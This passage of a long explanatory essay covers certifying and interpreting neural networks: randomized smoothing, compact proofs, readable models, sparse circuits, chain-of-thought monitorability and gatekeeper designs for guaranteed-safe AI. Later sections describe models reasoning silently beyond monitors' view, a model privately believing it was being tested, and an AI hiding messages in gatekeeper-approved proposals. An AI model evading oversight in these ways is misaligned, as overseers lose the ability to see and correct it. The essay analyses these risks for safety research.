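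Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found a way to avoid analyzing the network at all. Their method makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and gives the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the network gives the top answer for a share $p_A$ of all possible noisy copies, and the runner-up for a share $p_B$. Then no change to the picture smaller than

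$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the majority answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If nothing is known about the runner-up, the safe assumption is that it gets everything the top answer doesn't, so $p_B = 1 - p_A$. The formula then simplifies to

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

With noise of 0.5 and a top answer that wins 90% of the time, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, so the certified radius is about 0.64.

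This works because the noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and when an attacker changes the picture, the whole cloud moves. The network that loses its majority soonest is one whose boundary between two answers is flat and perpendicular to the movement, because then the most copies cross it. For that network, if the cloud moves a distance d, the top answer's share falls from 90% to $\Phi(1.28 - d/0.5)$, which is about 75% at a distance of 0.3 and 50% at 0.64. The proof doesn't depend on what is inside the network, so it applies to a network of any size.

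The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. A radius of 0.64 allows an attacker to change one colour value by 163 of its 255 levels. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in an ordinary ImageNet picture, each can change by less than half a level.

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a real network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower limit for it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. This took 110 seconds per picture, and each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Like the limit on the heater's failure rate, this guarantee is statistical, but it holds against a deliberate attacker and not only for typical inputs. Even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the certified radius is a little under four times the noise level.

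On ImageNet, randomized smoothing certified the correct answer for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37% at a radius of 1 and 12% at a radius of 3. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. The version used for a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 44% for the version used for a radius of 3.

### Certified and tested robustness

Several groups have since improved on these results. One approach uses a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. According to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), this approach still gives the best certified accuracy on ImageNet, although the paper's own method is 9 to 12 times faster.

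*LipNeXt* (2026) instead restricts the network's design so that its outputs can never change more than its inputs do. If the top answer's score leads by 1, no change to the input smaller than $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, can put another answer ahead. A single run of the network therefore gives a certificate, without noise or chance. Networks of this type used to do poorly on ImageNet, but LipNeXt, which has versions with a billion weights, beat earlier work by 8% at a radius of 1. The design is analyzable in one respect, because people can limit how fast its outputs change, but they still can't say why it calls a picture a cat.

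Ladner and colleagues also give figures for six networks that a researcher trained to be easy to certify. The figures are based on datasets of small images, and the limit applies to each colour value separately. "Undecided" means that α,β-CROWN had no answer after 1,000 seconds.

| Pictures and largest change allowed | Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
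| CIFAR-10, 2 of 255 levels | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 of 255 levels | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 of 255 levels | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 of 255 levels | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 of 255 levels | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 of 255 levels | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Certification comes with a large loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, ordinary networks classify well over 95% of pictures correctly. The networks with the best certified robustness to changes of 8 levels classify 57% of unaltered pictures correctly. The best networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for networks that have been tested with attacks but not certified, keep more than 70% accuracy against changes of the same size.

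Certified accuracy is a lower limit on a network's true robustness, because the checker may run out of time on a picture that is safe. Tested accuracy is an upper limit, because a better attack may succeed where the known ones failed. The true robustness of the wide CIFAR-10 network in the second row is between 60.3% and 74.6%, depending on how many of the undecided pictures are safe. For the standard network, it is between 66.0% and 72.6%. So the wide network might be more robust than the standard one, even though its certified accuracy is lower.

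Testing a network against known attacks gives only an upper limit on its robustness. Cohen and colleagues point out that researchers have broken many seemingly effective defences by inventing stronger attacks. A developer who relies on testing has to assume that this could happen again. Even so, the best networks evaluated this way are so much more accurate than those with proven guarantees that they may still be the better choice for somebody who needs accuracy and can tolerate some failures.

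Testing also scales much better than certification. Anyone can test a chatbot of any size by attacking it, but certification by smoothing may multiply the computation needed for an answer by tens or hundreds of thousands. As *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes, smoothing was designed for classification, where the network picks from a fixed list of answers. A chatbot, however, can write almost anything.

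Work on language models is still at an early stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an attempt to certify that the next token from GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, would stay the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the text. At one size of change, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. These certificates are not strict proofs, because the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor that came from experiments. A factor of 1.5 certified 54% of the samples, but some of those certificates were false, and raising the factor to 2 removed all the false ones the tests could find.

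### Proofs that use an explanation

All these methods treat a network either as a collection of units or as a black box. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether people could write a shorter proof if they understood how a network works. They trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network used for language models, to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each had about 8,300 weights. With only about 17 million possible inputs, a computer can try them all. This proves the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations.

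They then worked out what the networks had learned. Each network pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for every step up, and copies the numbers it attends to into its output. If 60 and 59 are both in the list, 60 gets more than three times as much attention as 59, so the network outputs 60. A proof can use this explanation to cover many inputs at once, but it has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

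One such proof needed four million times fewer operations than trying every input and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3% on average. Another needed 16 times fewer operations than that but guaranteed only 70.2%. The networks were equally accurate, so the difference comes entirely from what the proofs left unexplained. Gross and colleagues found leftover numbers in the weights that looked like noise. This noise does little harm in practice, but a proof has to cover the worst case in each part of the network, and these worst cases compound from one part to the next.

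These proofs also took a lot of human work, since people had to write a new one for every model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers with one shared list of features. The test model, TinyStories-Instruct-33M, has 33 million weights and writes English stories with the characteristics a user asks for. The proof limits the error in each layer l by

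$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \text{new error},$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer can double the error and adds 0.01 of its own, the limit after ten layers is about 10, a thousand times the error of the first layer. For the story model as a whole, the resulting guarantee was empty, meaning that it ruled nothing out. Within a single layer of one type it did establish something.

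The method gave useful guarantees for a network with 8,300 weights in 2024, but not yet for one with 33 million in 2026. For now it may be more useful as a way to grade explanations, which is how *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it. If somebody claims to understand a network, a good test is whether that understanding makes a proof shorter or its guarantee stronger.

### What would anyone prove about a chatbot?

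Better tools may well overcome these limits of scale. But even a perfect checker, able to answer any precise question about a model of any size within a second, couldn't establish whether a chatbot is harmless and honest, because nobody has a formal specification of either word. The theorems of Gross and colleagues can cover "any aspect of model performance for which we have a formal specification", and picking the largest of four numbers is easy to specify.

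There is no formal definition of a cat, so certified robustness requires only that a model's answer stay the same near a picture that a person has already labelled. This is reasonable for images because changing each colour value by one level never turns a cat into a dog. In text, however, changing one character can change the correct answer. A model that gave the same answer to "Can I take 2 of these tablets?" and "Can I take 20 of these tablets?" would be dangerous.

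Harm also depends on things outside the conversation. A list of household chemicals that produce a toxic gas when mixed can keep someone safe while cleaning, but it can also help a poisoner. A proof that the model never causes harm would need a mathematical description of its readers and what they do next. Proving honesty would require defining what the model believes and finding it in the weights. Proving that the model says only true things would require a formal description of the facts, and it still wouldn't prove honesty, because true statements can mislead.

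Developers could train a second network to score answers for harm, and try to prove that the chatbot's answers never get a bad score. But the specification would then be another opaque network that makes mistakes, like the reward model that scores convincing inventions above honest answers. An exhaustive search would be very good at finding those mistakes, so many of its counterexamples would probably be strange text that the second network wrongly scores as harmful. And a proof would not rule out harmful answers that the second network scores well.

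Testers don't have a definition of harm either, but they need one less, because a person can recognize a harmful answer without being able to define harm. A proof covers answers that nobody will read, so someone has to define harm beforehand in a form that a computer can apply. This seems to me a more serious obstacle than the number of cases, because faster computers and better algorithms don't remove it.

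### The case for narrow properties

People who work on verification can reply that a property can be worth proving even if it doesn't capture everything. The proofs that 123 software libraries don't crash rule out a class of attacks, although they don't show that the libraries give correct answers. Some of the programmes begun since 2023 check an AI's proposed actions, so they don't have to prove anything about the network.

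The competition includes a narrow property for chatbots, called safeNLP. European law requires a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human when somebody asks, so it has to recognize the question however the user words it. Its developers varied sentences that ask this by changing letters and words and by having a language model rephrase them. Another model turned every version into a list of 30 numbers. For each original sentence, the developers drew the smallest box containing all its variations, and asked whether a small network would recognize every point in the box as the same kind of question. They did the same for medical questions, where bad advice could be dangerous.

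The two best tools settled each of the 1,080 cases within 20 seconds. They proved the property for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662 (61%), even though the networks' developers had trained them to resist such failures. That failure rate may overstate the problem, since many points in a box don't correspond to any sentence. The proofs may also overstate the networks' reliability, because a user might word the question in a way that falls outside the box. The guarantee covers only the small network that recognizes the question, not the chatbot that answers it.

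Narrow proofs are more valuable when they cover most of what people need from the network. One set of 80 questions in the competition was about whether a network that controls a machine will keep it stable. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved that it will in 68 cases and found counterexamples in the other 12, which give an engineer specific situations to fix before turning the machine on.

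## Can a capable model be built so that people can read it?

A model is readable, or interpretable, if people can follow how it gets from its input to its answer. Readability is a weaker aim than proof, but it doesn't require anyone to define harm in advance, because an expert who follows the steps may recognize a mistake that nobody had thought to forbid. The expert may also miss the mistake, and a model that makes sense in the cases people have checked could still go wrong in others.

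### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers on an American project called Cost-Effective HealthCare trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Verma and Gill (2021), in slides about this work, compare a neural network with logistic regression, a simple method that gives each fact about a patient a weight and adds up the weights. When one patient who died was paired with one who survived, the network assigned the higher risk to the patient who died in 86% of pairs. Logistic regression did so in 77%.

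The researchers still chose logistic regression. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the network, explains why in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Another program, trained on the same records to learn simple rules, had produced one saying that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger for such patients, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often because they got better care, usually going straight into hospital and often into intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

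Suppose that under ordinary care pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma and 20% of those with it, but patients with asthma get intensive care, which cuts their death rate to 5%. The records then show death rates of 10% and 5%, and a model that fits them perfectly rates asthma patients as the safer group. If a hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home, it sends home the asthma patients, and their risk of death rises from 5% to 20%.

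Testing would not have exposed this. Researchers normally test a model on records held out from training, but those records contain the same pattern, so a model scores better for reproducing it. Doctors could have collected records without the pattern only by withholding intensive care from people with asthma, which would be unethical.

The network had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could check by looking at its weights. Logistic regression had learned it too, but in that model asthma had a single weight, which the researchers could change. They might have found a way to remove the pattern from the network as well, but they worried more about similar patterns that the rule program had missed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received unusually aggressive treatment, and the network might then have recommended sending them home.

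Caruana (2022) lists more patterns of this kind from a later readable model, in which chest pain, heart disease and an obstructed airway all appeared to lower the risk. He points out that the model is right for a health insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die given the care they actually receive, but wrong for a doctor deciding who needs that care. By reading the model, people could see that it predicted something different from what the doctors needed to know.

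They noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they already believed. A misleading pattern that agreed with medical opinion would have been much harder to spot.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wanted people to choose readable models for all high-stakes decisions. Her 2018 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, criticized the common practice of keeping an opaque "black box" model and using a separate method to explain its answers. Such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the black box could replace it. If an explanation fits 95% of a medical model's answers, at least one patient in 20 gets a false account, and nobody can tell which patients those are.

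Rudin also denied that readable models have to be less accurate. When data are noisy, many different models often predict about equally well, and some may be simple. Rudin gave the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. On data from Florida, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate as COMPAS.

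*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and says that most people never try to build a readable model. If that is true, the lack of a readable model that matches a given black box is weak evidence that none can be built.

How much accuracy readability costs seems to depend mainly on the type of data. The cost is often small when the data come in a table whose columns already mean something, such as age or blood pressure. For the pneumonia problem, Caruana and his colleagues later used a generalized additive model, which calculates a patient's probability of death, p, from

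$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

Each $f_i$ is a curve that shows how one fact, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of facts, and the model includes only a limited number of pairs. Doctors can look at every curve and correct any that mislead. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning Models for HealthCare*, such models are often as accurate as the most complex ones. Much of the network's lead in the 1990s may therefore have come from the crudeness of logistic regression, which has to represent the effect of age, for instance, as a straight line.

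*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) still described a trade-off between accuracy and readability as usual. The trade-off is hardest to avoid with pictures and text, because a single pixel or letter means almost nothing alone. A doctor would learn nothing from a curve showing exactly how the 5,000th pixel affects the diagnosis.

### Models that work through named concepts

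One way to make a model readable is to have it base its answers on concepts that people have chosen. A concept bottleneck model for knee X-rays might first estimate whether the joint is narrow and whether there are bone spurs, then grade the arthritis from those estimates alone. A doctor can check each estimate. But the model cannot use an important sign that is missing from the chosen concepts, and *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these models often lose accuracy for this reason.

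Designers can add a second channel for whatever the list leaves out. This improves accuracy, but people can't read what passes through the channel. The security kernels had a similar problem with trusted processes, which made the system usable but were exempt from the rule that the proof relied on.

The largest recent attempt to build a language model this way is Steerling-8B, from a company called Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, first built a list of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. They then trained a model with eight billion weights whose final internal state is a sum of three parts: k for the concepts on the list, u for other concepts that the model forms itself, and a remainder ε. The score for each possible next token y is

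$$k\cdot W_y+u\cdot W_y+\varepsilon\cdot W_y,$$

where $W_y$ is a list of weights for that token. Because this is a plain sum, people can see exactly how much each concept contributed.

Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a concept to change what the model writes. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept had been lowering their scores. They fixed this by subtracting the concept only from the scores it had raised.

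Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average test results of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Some of the gap presumably comes from the shorter training, so readability itself may account for only part of it. In smaller experiments covering a thousandfold range of computation, the concept layer imposed a small penalty that stayed the same as scale increased. These experiments make the design look slightly better than it is, because the concept list took up about 89% of the smallest models and only 4% of Steerling-8B. The small models therefore did unusually badly, and Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this exaggerates the improvement with size.

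A bigger reservation is that people can read only a small part of the model, because the concepts come at the end, after an ordinary network has done nearly all the computation. A person can see that a concept pushed the model towards a word, but not why the network activated the concept. One of the measures of readability also counts the model's own unnamed concepts as explained.

### OpenAI's sparse networks

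MIRI had looked for transparent foundations to replace gradient descent. A team at OpenAI kept gradient descent but restricted the network, aiming to make the whole calculation readable.

Each neuron in an ordinary network has many connections, and researchers have struggled to tell what many neurons do. One suspected cause is superposition. A network with more concepts than neurons may spread each concept over several neurons and use each neuron for several concepts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, discouraged this by forcing most weights to be zero, which left each neuron with few connections.

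The researchers trained small models on Python code in the usual way, except that after every adjustment of the weights, the training program kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. It kept all of them at first, then gradually kept fewer, usually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero could return if a later adjustment made it large enough.

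Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

In one task, the model must close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has nine connections. One signal marks the position of any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, the part of a transformer that copies information from earlier positions, finds the mark using the first signal and copies its type from the second.

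A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, because extra tokens dilute the average. If the threshold were 0.15, two open brackets among 10 tokens would give 0.2, enough to count as a list within a list. Two among 40 tokens would give only 0.05, and the model would leave out a bracket. The model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had read.

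Gao and colleagues worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Circuits for harder tasks were less tidy. The search can pick out any small part of the network that can do the task, which might not be the part the full model relies on. Removing a circuit badly damaged the model's performance, which suggests that the circuits matter, but Gao and colleagues accept that freezing neurons at their average is an imperfect test. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori repeated the main results and found evidence that the circuits do not match the model's true computations.

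Later work was more encouraging about individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can give a meaning to a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

None of this has reduced the main disadvantage, which is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. The chips used for AI are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so they save almost no time when most of the numbers in a block are scattered zeros. Digital's security kernel ran at 30% to 90% of normal speed, and even that slowdown was a drawback. With 100 times the computation, a $100 million training run would cost $10 billion.

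Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody will be able to build a frontier model this way. They hope instead to build readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and look for the same circuits in ordinary networks. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao writes that training has a "terrible cost", and he accepts the downside of having to train a special model because the circuits come out so clean. A year after the original work, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that it is still hard to keep such models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while the smallest version of GPT-2 had 124 million weights.

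### Reasoning that models write down

The most useful readable property of today's language models is their chain of thought, the intermediate steps they write out before they answer. Developers trained models to write these steps because it helped them solve harder problems, not for safety, but the steps also gave people a running account of the work in ordinary language.

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues explained in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) why a model's written reasoning might be informative and why it might not stay that way. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token. A hard enough problem takes more successive steps than those layers allow, so the model has to do some of its reasoning in text, writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Models also often write down reasoning they could have done internally.

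The text may not mean what it appears to mean. Madsen and colleagues object that a chain of thought may give a plausible reason unrelated to the computation that produced the answer. The argument from layers shows that the text carries information the model needs, but not that the information is in a form people will understand.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called the readability of a model's reasoning fragile. Training that rewards only correct final answers does not encourage a model to keep its reasoning understandable. Rewarding reasoning that looks good may be worse, because the model may learn to write what the graders like. Developers might also adopt designs that reason in internal states without putting the intermediate steps into words. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how readable the reasoning is and to consider this when deciding how to train and release models.

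Developers have a strong incentive to build models that reason in internal states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token can carry at most about 17 bits of information from one step to the next. An internal state of 4,096 numbers, with 16 bits each, can hold about 65,000 bits. A model could not use all of that space efficiently, but using more of it might make the model more capable.

Since then, the trend has been in the direction the paper warned about. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which drew partly on 25 expert interviews and warned that people's ability to oversee AI would probably erode unless somebody acted. By December, AISI had measurements from its own tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the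 properties that oversight depends on were weakening, some of them faster than the researchers had expected.

One test used mathematics problems that the model had to solve without writing any steps. AISI measured their difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no previously tested model had got past about six minutes. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

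These times are rough estimates and come only from mathematics. Many jobs that people now give to AI agents would take a person a day or more, so much of that work presumably still has to pass through text. But a single bad decision during a long job might need only a few minutes' thought, and a model may now be able to do that much thinking between writing one word and the next.

### Giving up on a full explanation

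As written reasoning becomes less informative, it matters more whether people can read the internal activity of ordinary networks. For years, the most ambitious aim of interpretability research was to explain every mechanism in a finished network, so that nobody would need a special design. Gross and colleagues used this kind of explanation in their compact proofs, but only for very small networks.

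Two leading teams have now turned away from that aim. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their group at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team there now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the company needed to find out why its models had misbehaved in real incidents. It also expected people to learn less and less from what models write.

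Working on ordinary networks is a reasonable choice, given how readable designs have performed. Additive models kept up with opaque ones on tables of meaningful facts, but nobody knows how to write a chatbot as a sum of curves. Weight-sparse networks fell behind by a factor of at least 100. Steerling-8B came fairly close to other models of its size, but only by leaving most of its calculation unread, and its results at frontier scale are only projected. Written reasoning kept pace with the frontier because it made models more capable, but it is becoming less informative as models need it less.

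Anthropic's team has had more success translating internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One describes an internal state in words, and the other tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. The better the rebuilt state matches the original, the more information the words must contain. During checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and other methods supported this finding.

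Nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions for being true or readable. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code, or include false statements that do not affect the rebuilding. The translator is also an opaque network, so this is the kind of explanation that Rudin warned against. Anthropic already uses tools of this sort to help monitor its deployed models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

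While these teams were lowering their aims, other researchers found that neurons in ordinary networks are easier to understand than most of the field had assumed. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activity count separately. Many researchers had stopped analyzing neurons and turned to sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express a model's activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give an equally sparse description. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) summarizes companion work at Anthropic in which a neuron rarely contributed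 two unrelated concepts at the same time.

If this holds for larger models, it weakens the case for using a hundred times the compute to get clean neurons. It helps less with understanding a whole calculation. If a calculation runs through 20 neurons and each independently has a 90% chance of being clear, all 20 will be clear only about 12% of the time. The connections between neurons are also a problem, because people can interpret many individual weights in sparse models but few in ordinary ones.

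A dictionary can still be useful. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text and found that the neurons usually did better than keyword searches, though worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. They also examined models that developers had put through "unlearning", which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who tested only the models' answers could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

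## Did the guaranteed-safety programmes begun since 2023 do better?

Readable models have fallen behind ordinary networks, and reading an ordinary network gives no guarantee. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way around both problems. An opaque AI can propose any action, but a separate program, the gatekeeper, allows the action only after checking that it meets a specification. People then have to understand the gatekeeper and the part of the world the AI acts on, but not the AI itself. The designers of security kernels had hoped for something similar when they tried to protect secrets from programs they didn't trust.

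### A gatekeeper for a power grid

Suppose an electricity company wants a neural network to set the total output of its generators once a second. The grid's frequency rises when the generators supply more power than customers use and falls when they supply less, and a large deviation from 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) can cause a blackout. The specification is that the frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz.

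The world model describes how the frequency changes. In a simplified version,

$$f' = f + 0.002\,(g-d),$$

where f is the frequency now, f′ is the frequency a second later, g is the power generated and d is the power customers use, both in megawatts. Nobody can predict exactly what customers will do, so the model assumes only that demand will be within 50 megawatts of the forecast. If the forecast is 1,000, demand could be anything from 950 to 1,050.

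The company also has a backup controller, a simple program that its engineers have analyzed completely. It wastes fuel, but the engineers have proved it can keep the frequency within the limits indefinitely if it takes over while the frequency is between 49.7 and 50.3 Hz. The gatekeeper therefore accepts a proposal only if the frequency will still be in this narrower band a second later, whatever the demand.

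If the frequency is 49.8 Hz, the network proposes 980 megawatts and demand is 1,050, the frequency will fall to 49.66 Hz. That is within the limits, but the backup is not guaranteed to recover from there, so the gatekeeper rejects the proposal and the backup takes over. The gatekeeper would have accepted anything from 1,000 to 1,200 megawatts.

The safety proof is short. The frequency starts in the narrower band, and every accepted proposal keeps it there. When a proposal is first rejected, the backup takes over while the frequency is still in that band and keeps it within the limits. None of the proof's assumptions are about the network, so it holds however the network works and whatever it proposes.

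| Where it enters | Assumption | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| World model (physics) | An imbalance of 1 megawatt changes the frequency by 0.002 Hz in a second | A power station disconnects, and the frequency begins to change faster |
| World model (people) | Demand stays within 50 megawatts of the forecast | Thousands of people put the kettle on when a football match ends |
| World model (equipment) | Meters are accurate, and generators produce what the controller orders | A meter sticks, or an intruder alters its readings |
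| Specification | A steady frequency is all that safety requires | The frequency is fine, but a power line overheats |
| Verifier | The gatekeeper calculates correctly | Its code has a bug |
| Backup | The backup starts when the gatekeeper calls it | It has not run for a year, and it fails |
| Isolation | The network can affect the grid only through its proposals | The network finds another route into the company's computers |

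Nora Ammann, who now directs a British programme on this approach, discusses this kind of backup arrangement in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The arrangement's main advantage is that the gatekeeper never has to check more than a step or two ahead.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how doubts about the world model weaken a guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the guarantee holds for n steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With one step a second and ε at one in a million, that minimum is about 92% for a day but almost zero for a year. The grid would probably do better, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to a blackout. But the calculation shows why they also recommend a monitor that compares the model's predictions with events and switches to the backup when the two differ.

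### What changes when the AI can stay opaque

Most of the earlier projects asked people to analyze the part of the system that did the difficult work. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the world the AI acts on may be much easier to understand. A gatekeeper for a chess program, for example, needs only the rules of chess to reject illegal moves. Those rules fit on a page, which is too little space to explain how to play well.

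The company can also replace the network with a better one and keep the same world model, specification, backup and proof. Digital's security kernel was out of date by the time it was ready, but a gatekeeper can work with the best AI available. In principle, this removes the biggest disadvantage of analyzable designs.

Some of the handicap remains, because a gatekeeper rejects every proposal that it cannot show to be safe, including good ones. A more cautious model is safer to rely on, but it lets the gatekeeper approve fewer of the AI's proposals. If the company is unsure about demand and widens the range from 50 megawatts to 200, then at 49.8 Hz the gatekeeper needs at least 1,150 megawatts to rule out a low frequency and at most 1,050 to rule out a high one. No proposal can satisfy both, so the backup runs the grid and the company gains nothing from its network.

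Critics also worry that a very capable AI could hide messages or harmful effects in proposals that pass every check. In the grid example, the network can choose any of 201 whole numbers from 1,000 to 1,200. This choice can carry about 7.7 bits of information a second, or some 80 kilobytes a day if the range stays that wide. Ammann proposes accepting a solution only if there is a proof that no other solution meets the requirements. For instance, the company could require the cheapest safe setting, if there is only one. The network could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This works for tasks with a single best answer, but not for writing a report, because there are many good ways to write one.

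### The claim that proof is the only path

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had made the much stronger claim that only proof can guarantee safe and controlled AGI, meaning AI with general abilities at or above the human level. They argued that no intelligence, however great, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. They thought a malicious AGI would very likely find a weakness in any system that nobody had proved safe.

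Their plan has three steps:

1. People use AI, including neural networks, to discover useful knowledge and methods.
2. AI turns these into ordinary programs that carry proofs of their own safety.
3. A global standard requires powerful hardware to refuse any program without such a proof.

Unlike the gatekeeper proposal, this plan requires the AI in use to be analyzable. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that the finished programs would generally not be neural networks, which they considered too messy to verify. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small success with the second step. An automated tool analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program that did the same thing. The researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training examples. Addition has an exact definition and a short program can do it, but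 it is much less clear that a short program could do what a language model does.

The third step extends far beyond AI. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. In their plan, the design program, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each work only if given a proof of safety. They compare this to drug regulation, where a company must satisfy experts before selling a medicine, except that the hardware would enforce the rules automatically. Tegmark has said that AGI without quantitative safety limits should be illegal.

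If "guarantee" means a proof, then almost by definition only proof can give one, but it still needs to be argued that a proof about a formal model would keep people safe. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that for 15 years the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorized launch was "00000000". They use this to show how poor the security of critical systems has been, but it also shows a limit of their method. Even if engineers had proved that the missiles would launch only with the correct code, anyone who guessed eight zeros could have launched them.

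Both men also helped write the 2024 paper, which makes more modest claims. In it, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend their approach as one part of a portfolio that includes testing and interpretability, and say that other routes to a guarantee may exist.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

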